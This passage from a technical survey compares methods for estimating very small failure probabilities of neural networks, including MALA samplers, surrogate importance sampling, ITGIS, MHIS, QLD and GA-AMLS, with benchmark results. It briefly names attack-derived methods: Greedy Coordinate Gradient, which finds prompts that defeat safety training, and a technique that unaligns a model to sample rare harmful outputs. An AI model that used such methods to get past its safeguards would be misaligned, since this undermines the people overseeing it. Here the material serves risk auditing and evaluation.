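At β = 0 this distribution is D. As β grows, it approaches D conditioned on failure, and Z(β) approaches p. The algorithm raises β in small steps, estimates the ratio of Z(β) between neighbouring steps, and multiplies these ratios to estimate p, as with a ladder of tilts. The exponent is zero for any input that fails, so a large β doesn't push the samples toward more extreme failures, whereas an ordinary tilt would.

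The chains run on Gaussian vectors, which a fixed formula converts into uniform pixel noise. Tit and colleagues compared MALA, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a random walk on this ladder with the original splitting code of Webb and colleagues. They counted each gradient as two model runs. On a linear test problem with a known probability of 10⁻⁶, the advantage of using gradients disappeared as the budget grew, but it remained large when the probability was 10⁻¹².

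| Classifier and noise | Reference probability | Result without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Splitting needed about 500 moves per level |
| MNIST, ε = 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Less bias, but more variance than with gradients |
| MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, ε = 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Both methods gave estimates that were too low |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Splitting returned zero; the random walk on the ladder came closer |

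On the hardest MNIST problem, the gradient samplers came close to the reference with five to ten moves per stage. Using ten moves instead of 500 cuts model runs by less than a factor of 50, because each gradient move takes more computation and the smooth ladder has more stages. The gradient methods still gave less variable estimates for the same number of runs.

Gradients explain only part of the improvement. On ResNet18, the random walk came near the reference without using gradients, while the older splitting code returned zero. The smooth ladder and the Gaussian coordinates probably account for some of the improvement. The comparison also averages the logarithms of the estimates, which makes a method whose estimates vary widely look too low even if it is unbiased.

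The reference probabilities come from long runs of the Hamiltonian sampler itself, so they would leave out any failure region that this sampler always misses. For the MNIST problem with a failure probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, about 600 million direct draws would estimate this probability independently to within 10%. Webb and colleagues had already made 5 billion draws on a network of similar size in 20 minutes.

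With only one move per stage, both gradient samplers underestimated the MNIST probability at ε = 0.15. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was slightly less efficient than MALA, even though MALA is its special case with one step per path. Tit and colleagues suspect that their automatic method chose the path length poorly. Neither sampler works on models without usable gradients, such as random forests.

All of these chains were adjusted. Every gradient move ended with the Metropolis–Hastings correction, and the random-walk methods also rejected moves to preserve their target distributions. None of the comparisons included ULA, so they don't measure how much the correction improves an estimate for an image classifier.

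### Starting from an attack

An adversarial attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network fail. Tit and colleagues cite a result that random noise must typically be stronger than this change by a factor on the order of √d to cause a failure, where d is the number of inputs. For an MNIST image, √d is about 28. Attacks can therefore find failures easily even when the probability of failure under random noise is very small.

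*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to direct importance sampling toward vulnerable regions. Tit and Furon report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet's.

The nearest failure becomes a poorer guide to p as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the noise comes from a standard Gaussian vector and the nearest failing vector is 4.75 units from the origin. If the boundary of the failure region is flat, p is about 10⁻⁶. If the boundary instead curves away slightly, it recedes by, say, x²/2,000 for a displacement x in each of the other directions. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, these small amounts add up to about 1.5 units, and p falls to roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The attack would find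 the same nearest failure in both cases.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) applies Deep Importance Sampling to a traffic-sign classifier, a component of self-driving cars, and reports a more than 600-fold efficiency gain when estimating a very small misclassification rate. This rate covers only the classifier, under a chosen input distribution. Estimating a crash probability would also require knowing how often the car meets such signs and what it does after misreading one.

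### A cheap model as the guide

Sometimes each run of the model takes so much computation that even a few thousand are too many. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, let a cheaper approximation, called a surrogate, decide where to run the expensive model. Let g(x) be the surrogate's safety margin, which is negative when it predicts failure. The proposal is

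q(x) = D(x) · exp(−ℓ · tanh(g(x))) / Z.

The constant ℓ sets how strongly the proposal favours predicted failures. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the largest importance weight can be at most e^(2ℓ) times the smallest, which is about 680 for ℓ = 3.26. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw about a million inputs from D and run the surrogate on them to estimate Z.
2. Run MALA on q, using the surrogate's gradient.
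3. Pick some of the chain's states, run the expensive model on them, and weight each failure by D(x)/q(x).

A poor surrogate increases the variance of the estimate but doesn't bias it, as long as the chain samples q correctly. Failures that the surrogate classifies as safe are the main danger, because the chain seldom visits them and they have large weights when it does.

Cheng and Doostan tested the method on engineering and synthetic problems with failure probabilities mostly between 1% and 5%. The errors below are root-mean-square errors relative to the true probability.

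| Problem | Inputs | Error of the surrogate alone | Error with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow through a borehole | 8 | 5% | 0.3% |
| The same, with rarer failures and a worse surrogate | 8 | 36% | 1% |
| Synthetic function | 1,000 | 64% | About 20% |
| Heat flow, with a neural network as surrogate | 400 | 85% | 65% |

On the second borehole problem, the method's error was about a tenth of direct sampling's. The heat-flow estimate had an error of 65%, which is imprecise but still an improvement given that it used fewer than 100 computationally demanding runs. On the synthetic function, the method beat direct sampling only up to about 300 such runs, because its bias stayed at about 2% however many more Cheng and Doostan added.

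They attribute the bias to inaccurate Langevin sampling. Slow mixing is the most likely cause, since they used MALA, which doesn't have ULA's permanent discretisation bias. On the synthetic function, the step size was 10⁻⁵ and the burn-in lasted 10,000 steps. The noise moves each input by only about 0.45 during the burn-in, while the allowed range runs from −1 to 1. If the chain started at the centre, as Cheng and Doostan's chains typically did, it would still have been too close to the centre when they began collecting samples.

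They also tested MALA on a one-dimensional proposal with two failure regions, and the pooled samples covered both. But all 100 chains started midway between the regions, and the barrier was only about 4 units high in log density. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a chain that starts inside one region can find another.

Failure rates near 1% are also much easier to estimate than the rates that motivate this kind of work. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, the surrogate is perfect, and its margin is large enough that tanh is close to −1 for failures and 1 elsewhere. For half the chain's states to be failures, ℓ must be about 6.9, and failures then contribute half of Z. A million draws from D contain one failure on average, so the estimate of Z has a relative error of about 50%, which carries over to the estimate of p. The analyst would need many more surrogate runs or a ladder of increasing tilts.

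Surrogates raise a further problem when a regulator must accept the result. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, argues that guarantees of eventual convergence are too weak for certification, because an analyst whose model is slow to run can never tell whether the sample is large enough for the guarantees to apply. He favours upper bounds that hold at the sample size used and are ideally less than ten times the true probability. He finds that most surrogate-based methods cannot yet provide such bounds.

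## Searching over text inputs

A Langevin chain on images can take steps as small as necessary because pixel values can change by any amount. With text, the chain can only replace one token with another, and even a closely related token may change the model's output completely.

### Why a Langevin step does not produce text

A language model first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding. The score is a smooth function of these vectors, so it has a gradient, but only the embeddings of tokens are valid inputs. A Langevin step from one embedding almost always ends at a vector that is not the embedding of any token.

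Rounding to the nearest token makes the input valid again, but small steps almost always round back to the token they started from. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with one-number embeddings, −1 and 1, and the gradient is zero. With h = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. A step from −1 must be longer than 1, or more than seven standard deviations, to round to the other token, which happens about once in a trillion steps.

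Eshra and colleagues run their chains entirely in a continuous space, sampling Gaussian vectors and rounding them to tokens. All the vectors that round to the same prompt have the same score, so the score's gradient is zero almost everywhere and the chains can't use it.

### Gradients as proposals

A sampler can instead use the gradient to choose which replacement tokens to propose. A one-hot vector represents the token at position i. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the score has a gradient with respect to every entry, including those that are 0.

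Let gᵢ(v) be the gradient entry for token v at position i. Replacing the current token u with v should change the score by about

gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(u).

One backward pass through the network gives this prediction for every token at every position. With 30 positions and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, computing the true changes would take about 1.4 million forward passes. The predictions are rough because they extend a local slope over the whole distance between two tokens.

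Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, build a discrete version of the Langevin step from such gradients. The discrete Langevin proposal keeps MALA's proposal density, proportional to exp(−‖y − x − h∇log π(x)‖²/(4h)), but allows only valid sequences y. Expanding the square and dropping the term without y gives

q(y | x) ∝ exp(½∇log π(x) · (y − x) − ‖y − x‖²/(4h)).

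Both terms are sums over positions, so the proposal splits into a separate distribution over the vocabulary for each position, as *Regularized Langevin Dynamics for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) also notes. The sampler computes 30 distributions over 48,262 tokens instead of one over 48,262³⁰ sequences, and it can change several tokens at once.

The factor of one half makes forward and backward moves nearly balance. If the linear prediction were exact, the gradient term would contribute √(π(y)/π(x)). Then π(x)q(y | x) would be proportional to √(π(x)π(y)) times a distance term that is the same in both directions, and it would differ from π(y)q(x | y) only in the proposal's normalising constant.

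The step size h behaves very differently here than in ordinary ULA. Any two different one-hot vectors are a squared distance of 2 apart, so every token replacement has the same penalty factor, exp(−1/(2h)). If the gradient is zero and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, a given position changes about once in 1.5 million steps at h = 0.02. At h = 0.1, it changes in 99.7% of steps, so the proposal replaces almost the whole sequence.

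This rules out the usual remedy for ULA's bias, which is to shrink the step size. Zhang, Liu and Liu prove convergence results for their sampler without the Metropolis–Hastings correction. But Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, show that on targets whose log density is quadratic, the number of steps needed to mix grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. An unadjusted sampler for text is therefore either biased or extremely slow.

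The Metropolis–Hastings correction also has to fix larger errors on text than on images. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, u and v, with target probabilities of 73% and 27%. Misleading gradients cause the sampler to propose v from u with probability 95%, and u from v with probability 73%. Without the correction, the chain spends 57% of its time on v. The correction accepts only 28% of the proposed moves from u to v, which brings v's share back to 27%.

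### Text samplers that miss their target

Several text samplers with Langevin or Hamiltonian steps omit this correction or cannot compute it properly. Du and colleagues examined three of them, COLD, MuCoLa and SVS, and found that none converges to the distribution it was designed to sample.

COLD runs Langevin dynamics over continuous vectors, including vectors that don't correspond to any token. The language model still computes a number for these vectors, but the resulting density isn't guaranteed to resemble the distribution over real text.

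MuCoLa takes a Langevin step and rounds to the nearest embeddings. It uses only the gradients at real tokens, which don't determine how probable those tokens are relative to each other. For example, log π could be flat around each of two embeddings but 5 higher at one than at the other. MuCoLa would move between them as if they were equally probable, although one is about 150 times as probable.

SVS divides the space into regions around the embeddings and assumes that all the regions have the same Gaussian volume. This is true for some simple vocabularies, such as one with two symmetric tokens, but not for those of real language models.

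Adding a Metropolis–Hastings step to MuCoLa isn't practical. The acceptance rule depends on the probability that a noisy step rounds to a particular token, which is an integral over an irregular region in a high-dimensional space. Du and colleagues therefore add the Metropolis–Hastings step to a discrete proposal whose probabilities are easy to compute, much like that of Zhang, Liu and Liu.

The researchers had to make two changes to get this to work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A few coordinates of the embeddings dominated the squared distance and led to frequent rejections, so they measured distance with a different norm. Once the text had become reasonably fluent, the sampler proposed changing at most one token at a time, and about 15% of its proposals changed nothing. At that stage they switched to a sampler that always proposes replacing exactly one token.

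On GPT-2, the corrected chains reached the same average log probability as 2,000 ordinary samples from the model, while MuCoLa settled at a different value. The researchers then used each method to generate restaurant reviews about a given type of food. An independent classifier labeled 58% of MuCoLa's reviews as matching the requested type, compared with 99% for the combination of corrected samplers. The corrected samplers also used different proposals from MuCoLa's, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement.

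A sampler with the wrong long-run distribution can still produce useful sentences, but it would bias a failure estimate, just as ULA does.

### Independent-token gradient importance sampling

Wu and Hilton use one-hot gradients in two methods for estimating how often a small transformer ranks a target token t first. The tokens are independent under the input distribution D, so D(x) = D₁(x₁) · … · D_k(x_k) for a sequence of k tokens. Both methods use the logit of the target token, Mₜ(x), as their score.

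Independent-token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but makes helpful ones more likely:

qᵢ(v) = Dᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T) / Zᵢ.

Here sᵢ(v) is the average of gᵢ(v) over sequences drawn from q, and T controls the strength of the tilt. Since s depends on q and q depends on s, the method refines them in turn:

1. Start with q equal to D.
2. Draw a batch of sequences from q, compute the one-hot gradients of Mₜ, and average them to update s.
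3. Recompute q from s, and repeat until the scores settle.
4. Draw sequences from q and average their weights, counting a sequence that doesn't fail as zero.

The weight of a failing sequence is

w(x) = D(x)/q(x) = ∏ᵢ Zᵢ · exp(−sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Each Zᵢ is a sum over one vocabulary, so we can calculate the weights exactly. The draws are independent and need no burn-in. The estimate is unbiased if none of its sequences were used to choose q.

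ITGIS performs poorly when failure depends on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. For a rarer failure of this kind, suppose D picks each token uniformly from 100 possibilities and the model fails only when the tokens match within each of four separate pairs of positions, which has probability 10⁻⁸. Averaged over D, no token is more helpful than any other, so q stays equal to D and ITGIS is no better than direct sampling. If noise in the averages breaks the tie, q may concentrate on one set of matching tokens, which accounts for only one hundred-millionth of the failures.

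### Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) removes the independence assumption from the sampling distribution. It tilts D by the target logit of the whole sequence, so that q(x) = D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z, and samples q with a Markov chain:

1. Pick a position i at random.
2. Compute the one-hot gradient of Mₜ at the current sequence, and draw a replacement v with probability proportional to Dᵢ(v) · exp(gᵢ(v)/T).
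3. Accept or reject the new sequence with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which also requires the gradient there to find the probability of proposing the reverse move.

Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses one-hot gradients to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. If Mₜ were exactly linear in the token at position i, the second step would draw from that token's conditional distribution under q, and the chain would accept every proposal. In the matching-pairs example, the gradient can favour the token that matches the current partner. ITGIS loses this information by averaging over all partners.

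The proposal contains no penalty for distance between embeddings. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which steers a language model toward better replies, also drops the distance term. Du and colleagues warn that unrestricted moves lead to near-zero acceptance, because the linear prediction is very inaccurate over the whole embedding space. MHIS is partly protected if D allows only a small set of tokens or if T is large, since both limit the effect of a bad gradient on the proposal.

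As with any exponential tilt, D cancels from the importance weight:

w(x) = D(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T).

The last line of the pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's paper inverts this weight, so implementations of MHIS should use the formula above. Suppose T = 1 and two failing sequences are equally probable under D, but the first has a target logit 2 higher. The chain visits the first sequence e², or about 7.4, times as often as the second. The correct weight cancels this factor, but the inverted weight would multiply by it again, so the first sequence would count about 55 times as much as the second.

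Unlike ITGIS, MHIS has to estimate the normalizing constant Z. It uses the harmonic-mean identity, which is reliable only for mild tilts. MHIS also scores sequences by the target logit, but the model fails only if that logit is the largest. A sequence that raises the logit of "tree" may raise the logit of "trees" even more, so a chain can spend much of its time on high-scoring sequences that don't make the model fail.

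### The benchmark and its loss

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and on eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters and tokens from Python code followed by a colon. For each model and distribution, they drew 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then randomly chose 256 target tokens from those with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

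Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target. With that budget, direct sampling would estimate a probability of zero about 52% of the time, even for the most likely targets in the range.

To score an estimate p̂ against the true probability p, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss:

L(p, p̂) = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

This loss is zero when p̂ = p and depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss whether p is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. It penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 94, one 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

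Since the methods do return zeros, Wu and Hilton first pass every estimate through a fitted correction, replacing p̂ with

a · p̂^c + b.

They choose a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution to minimise the loss. The fit for each target token leaves out that token's true probability. The constant b replaces the zeros with a positive number, and a and c can correct errors that follow a regular pattern across tokens.

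A useful baseline is to report the average of the true probabilities for every token, which is the best single number under this loss. A method that always returned zero would end up close to this baseline after the correction, because the fit would set b near that average.

The table gives average losses, along with the size of a single error that would have the same loss.

| Method and model | Average loss | Equivalent underestimate | Equivalent overestimate |
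|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 4 layers | 2.62 | 5.3 times | 36 times |
| ITGIS, 4 layers | 1.92 | 4.4 times | 18 times |
| MHIS, 4 layers | 1.48 | 3.8 times | 11 times |
| ITGIS, 1 layer | 1.37 | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| MHIS, 1 layer | 1.55 | 3.9 times | 12 times |

On the four-layer model, even the best method therefore has the same average loss as an estimator that is always 3.8 times too low or always 11 times too high. The true probabilities span a factor of 10,000, so these estimates are informative but rough. Wu and Hilton also found that importance sampling outperformed extrapolation from activations, including Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

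ITGIS does better on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, likely because deeper models respond more to combinations of tokens, which only MHIS can account for. In the one-layer model, the separate effects of tokens probably matter more, and ITGIS benefits from independent samples and exact importance weights.

### Zero estimates and temperature

The fitted correction makes the methods look more useful than they would be in practice. Parulekar and Liu ran ITGIS and MHIS on the same benchmark and found that both frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that triggered those tokens. The correction uses the true probabilities of other rare tokens to turn those zeros into positive numbers. A developer estimating an unknown failure probability would not have those true probabilities to fit the correction, and so would get zero.

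Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a loss that can score raw estimates, the shifted-power Bregman loss:

B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂.

With ε = 0 and α = 2, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss. With ε = 0 and α = 1.5, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor receive the same penalty. A positive ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. Each loss is multiplied by p^(α − 2) so that errors on rare and common tokens count about equally.

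Zero estimates still dominate the average loss. At α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the values Parulekar and Liu use, a tenfold error on a token with probability 10⁻⁷ has a weighted loss of about 3, while a zero estimate has a loss of about 330. The loss for a zero estimate depends heavily on ε, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude. Calculating the loss still requires the true probabilities, but they no longer improve the estimates.

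The benchmark's reference values are uncertain for the least likely tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about 4.3 times in 2³² samples, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%. This noise explains little of the measured loss, since a perfect estimator would have an average loss of only about 0.1 on such tokens.

Both methods also depend on the parameter T, which Wu and Hilton tuned separately for each method, model and distribution, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Direct sampling can measure these probabilities with modest compute, so this tuning, unlike the fitted correction, would be possible in practice. But the value of T that works best for fairly rare tokens may tilt the sampling too weakly for much rarer ones.

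If the score is Gaussian, the mismatch is mild. A tilt suited to a probability of 10⁻⁴ centres the samples at about 3.7, while failures of probability 10⁻⁸ start at 5.6. About 3% of the samples fail, and 1,000 independent draws with a known Z give a relative error of 23%, compared with 8% for a tilt suited to 10⁻⁸. The loss of accuracy could be much greater if the rarer token requires a particular combination of inputs that has no effect on more common tokens.

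### Beyond independent tokens and single-token outputs

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes this setting as a simple one for comparing estimators. In real prompts, each word depends on the others. ITGIS would work poorly on them because sampling tokens independently produces mostly nonsense, and the few sensible sequences would have enormous weights.

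MHIS can in principle handle dependent tokens, because the chain needs only the ratio of D at two sequences. For example, D could be a second language model's distribution over text. The target would then be that distribution multiplied by an exponential factor, the kind of target that Du and colleagues sample in their restaurant-review experiment. Each proposal would take more computation, since replacing an early token changes the probability of every token after it.

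A chain can also have trouble moving between two fluent texts when the texts between them are improbable. To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles" by replacing one word at a time, it must pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". If both are a million times less probable than the real names, the chain will accept the first replacement only about once in a million proposals, unless a higher score makes up for the lower probability. Replacing both words at once avoids the improbable step, but the sampler has to propose the right pair.

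Newer discrete samplers address parts of this problem. *Slithering Through Gaps* (2026) presents a gradient-based sampler for discrete distributions with isolated regions of high probability. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) changes the gradient in the discrete Langevin proposal to push the chain away from places it has already visited, without extra gradient evaluations. Both could help a chain move between known kinds of failure, but neither can provide a useful gradient where the score is flat.

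*Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms* (2026) instead improves how well an unadjusted sampler converges. In its experiments, the new algorithms outperform Gibbs sampling, a standard method that redraws one coordinate at a time from its exact conditional distribution. The results are for strings of bits, while a text sampler would need tens of thousands of possible values per position. The paper leaves larger sets of values to future work.

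The restriction to one output token is harder to remove. A single logit measures how close a model is to outputting "tree", but a harmful reply may contain hundreds of tokens and can be worded in too many ways to list. A search that raised the probability of one fixed harmful sentence would miss the others. A grader can recognise many wordings, but if it scores only the finished text, it provides no gradient with respect to the prompt.

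A proposal can also generate whole sequences instead of replacing tokens one at a time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes a language model's weights so that it produces the rare event more often, then uses the altered model as the importance-sampling distribution. Because a language model generates text from left to right and gives the probability of each token, the altered model can draw sequences independently, with exact importance weights and no unknown Z.

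## Langevin sampling on a language model's activations

The last layer of a transformer produces a vector for each position in the text, and the next token depends only on the vector at the final position. In the small transformers of Wu and Hilton's benchmark, this activation vector has 512 entries. LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard length, and the model then multiplies it by a matrix to get the 48,262 logits. The event "the top-ranked token is 'tree'" therefore corresponds to a region of a continuous 512-dimensional space, where Langevin steps can be arbitrarily small.

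Working in this space also reduces computation. Computing the logits from one activation vector takes about 49 million arithmetic operations, roughly a seventh of a full run of the two-layer model, and the reduction grows with the size of the model. The analyst also doesn't need to know the probability of any prompt, as long as they can draw prompts from D. The Alignment Research Center points out that its activation methods, unlike ITGIS, could therefore run unchanged on prompts from a generative model.

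One drawback is that nobody has a formula for the distribution of activations that D produces, so the analyst has to fit a distribution to a sample of activations and extrapolate it to a region that no sampled input reached. Another is that the method outputs activation vectors, so a tester has no failing prompt to check.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton extrapolate by assuming independence. Their Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on the activation vector after LayerNorm:

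1. Run the model on n inputs from D and record the vector for each.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and transforming them so that the coordinates have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token ranks first, and call its direction d.
4. Split each whitened vector into a part a along d and a part b perpendicular to d.
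5. Combine every a with every b to get n² synthetic vectors, and report the share for which the target token ranks first.

With n = 65,536, this gives 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, so the smallest non-zero estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because the logits are linear in the vector, the successful values of a for any given b form an interval. The computer can therefore use a sorted list to count the a's inside that interval instead of checking every vector.

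Recombination helps only if both parts contribute to the failure. Suppose the target token ranks first whenever a exceeds 4.75, regardless of b. If a is Gaussian, only about one in 15 sets of 65,536 samples contains such a value, and QLD does no better than direct sampling. If failure instead requires both an unusual a and an unusual b, each present in one input in 10,000, a set contains six or seven of each on average. QLD then estimates a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸, with a relative error of around 55%.

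That estimate is correct only if a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. The true probability is 10⁻⁴ if the same inputs produce both unusual values and zero if no input produces both, and the overall correlation can be zero in either case. On the benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's errors are mostly overestimates, which are largest for the rarest tokens.

### Splitting in activation space

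Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination with multilevel splitting. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), runs as follows:

1. Draw 65,536 inputs from D and record each activation vector before LayerNorm.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance Σ, choose a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and whiten each vector a (now the whole vector) to u = (a − μ)A⁻ᵀ.
3. Take as the prior π(u) a product of 512 independent Student's t distributions with ν = 5.
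4. Define the score s(u) as the logit of the target token minus the largest other logit. To compute it, convert u back to a and apply LayerNorm and the output matrix.
5. Run multilevel splitting from 2,000 recorded activations, with each level at the 60th percentile of the scores, so that about 40% of the particles survive.
6. At each level, move every particle with 900 MALA steps that target π, and reject any proposal that scores below the level.

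Whitening matters because a few raw coordinates have variances orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so no single step size suits them all. The method samples before LayerNorm because the vectors after it lie on a curved surface, and a Gaussian step would move them off it.

For a token with probability 10⁻⁶, the estimate is a product of 16 factors, and the particles make about 27 million proposals. Only the first factor comes from real activations, and the other 15 come from chains that sample π, so the method estimates the probability of failure under π. Ideal sampling would make that estimate accurate, but it would not correct for a difference between π and the true distribution of activations.

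### A drift that ignores the score

The "gradient" in the method's name is the gradient of the prior. In each coordinate, the drift is

∂log π/∂u = −6u / (5 + u²).

As with any conditioned target, the drift contains no information about the score, and so none about the target token. It pulls particles toward typical activations, which usually have lower scores. Particles get closer to failure only through random noise and the selection of survivors. A smooth sequence of targets, like the one Tit and colleagues used on image classifiers, would add the score's gradient to the drift, but Parulekar and Liu's comparisons do not include one.

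The pull is also weak in the tail. At u = 1 it is −1, the same as for a standard Gaussian, but at u = 10 it is −0.57 instead of −10. The chain is almost a random walk there, which affects failures that need a few extreme coordinates. If a failing activation instead lies 5 units away, with the distance spread equally over all 512 coordinates, each coordinate shifts by only 0.22 and the drift works normally.

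The drift still helped in the tuning experiments. Parulekar and Liu compared settings on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The best random-walk version had a median of 2.10 times the loss of the best MALA version, even though it made 1,500 proposals per level and MALA made 750. A Gaussian prior had a median of 5.12 times the loss of a matching Student's t prior. The choice of prior mattered more than the choice of sampler, even on tokens much more common than those the method is meant for. The experiments did not include an unadjusted sampler, so they don't measure the effect of the Metropolis–Hastings correction.

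### Good mixing and wrong answers

Parulekar and Liu ran several checks on the chains, which mostly passed. Acceptance rates stayed near the target of 0.57, including in runs whose estimates were far too low. In the runs they examined for autocorrelation, a chain took only about 9 to 13 steps to produce the equivalent of an independent draw of the score, and each level has 900 steps.

They also repeated the estimate five times for each of 264 tokens. The typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a log₁₀ scale, or a factor of 1.26. In theory, ideal splitting with these settings would give about 0.05 at a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the method behaves much as predicted. But the errors varied far more from token to token, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 3.1, or factors of 5 to about 1,300, so five runs for a token can agree closely and still all be a thousand times too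 low.

Particles that were all confined to one cluster of failures could pass the same checks, which track only the score and the acceptance rate. But the prior is the more likely cause, because changing it had such a large effect. Parulekar and Liu varied ν for 12 tokens on the two-layer model, with random hexadecimal characters as input, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low.

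| Prior in each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Student's t, ν = 5 | 1 of 12 |
| Student's t, ν = 10 | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

ν made little difference on Python code or English words. A developer with a new input distribution would not know whether ν matters there, and could not find out from the acceptance rate or repeated runs.

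Treating the coordinates as independent is another weakness, which GA-AMLS shares with QLD in a different form. Along the direction that weights all 512 coordinates equally, extreme values in single coordinates mostly average out under the independent prior, so the probability of lying more than 5 standard deviations out is below 10⁻⁶. A multivariate Student's t with the same ν scales all the coordinates together, which raises that probability to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. When Parulekar and Liu tried the multivariate version on the hexadecimal tokens, the number of severe underestimates fell from one to zero. One token is very little evidence, but the calculation gives good reason to expect an effect.

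The width of the prior may cause errors in the other direction. In the published pseudocode, each coordinate has a standard Student's t distribution with ν = 5, which has a variance of 5/3, while the whitened real activations have a variance of 1. Particles that start about 22.6 units from the centre therefore spread out toward 29.2 units. LayerNorm cancels part of this stretch because it rescales every vector, and it would cancel all of it if the mean activation were zero. Any remaining stretch tends to make rare tokens look more common, so some of the method's accuracy may come from offsetting errors.

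### How the cost of an underestimate changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu compare the methods with their shifted-power loss, in which a larger exponent α penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates. The loss penalizes both equally at α = 1.5. At α = 2, with ε set to zero, an estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of 992, and one 1,000 times too high has a loss of 5.9. For audits of catastrophic risk, they suggest values of α between 3 and 6, which would widen the gap.

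The table gives average losses over the eight input distributions, using raw estimates.

| Layers | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, GA-AMLS does better on two of the models and roughly ties on the third. When underestimates are penalized much more, QLD does better on all three. Both do better than ITGIS and MHIS, whose losses were at least 225 at α = 1.5 and above 80,000 at α = 2 because of their zero estimates. Wu and Hilton found the opposite ranking using estimates adjusted by their fitted correction. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

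The tie on the two-layer model comes entirely from the hexadecimal inputs. Over the other seven distributions, the average loss at α = 1.5 is about 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. None of these losses is small, since an estimator would have a loss of 17 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. Here, though, a minority of very bad estimates accounts for much of the average.

Despite its advantage at α = 2, QLD must severely underestimate some probabilities on the two-layer model. Its average loss on that model is 2,017, while even overestimating a token's probability of 10⁻⁹ as 1 would give a loss of only about 20.

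The reversal has a statistical explanation. Suppose an estimator's errors are Gaussian on a log scale, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of a factor of 10. Leaving the estimates alone gives the lowest average weighted loss at α = 1.5, but at α = 2 the loss is lowest if they are all multiplied by a safety factor of about 14. QLD's upward bias acts as a crude version of this factor. A developer could apply one to GA-AMLS too, but the right size depends heavily on the spread of the errors. It is about 4 for the smallest spread that Parulekar and Liu measured between tokens, but for the largest it is a useless 10¹¹ or so.

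The ranking also depends on how rare the tokens are. For probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, GA-AMLS had average losses of 18 to 19 at α = 1.5, and QLD had losses of 95 to 139. Above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD had lower losses on the two-layer model (15 against 89) and the four-layer model (10 against 31). So I would use GA-AMLS only for the rarest tokens, and compare it with QLD even there.

### The amount of computation

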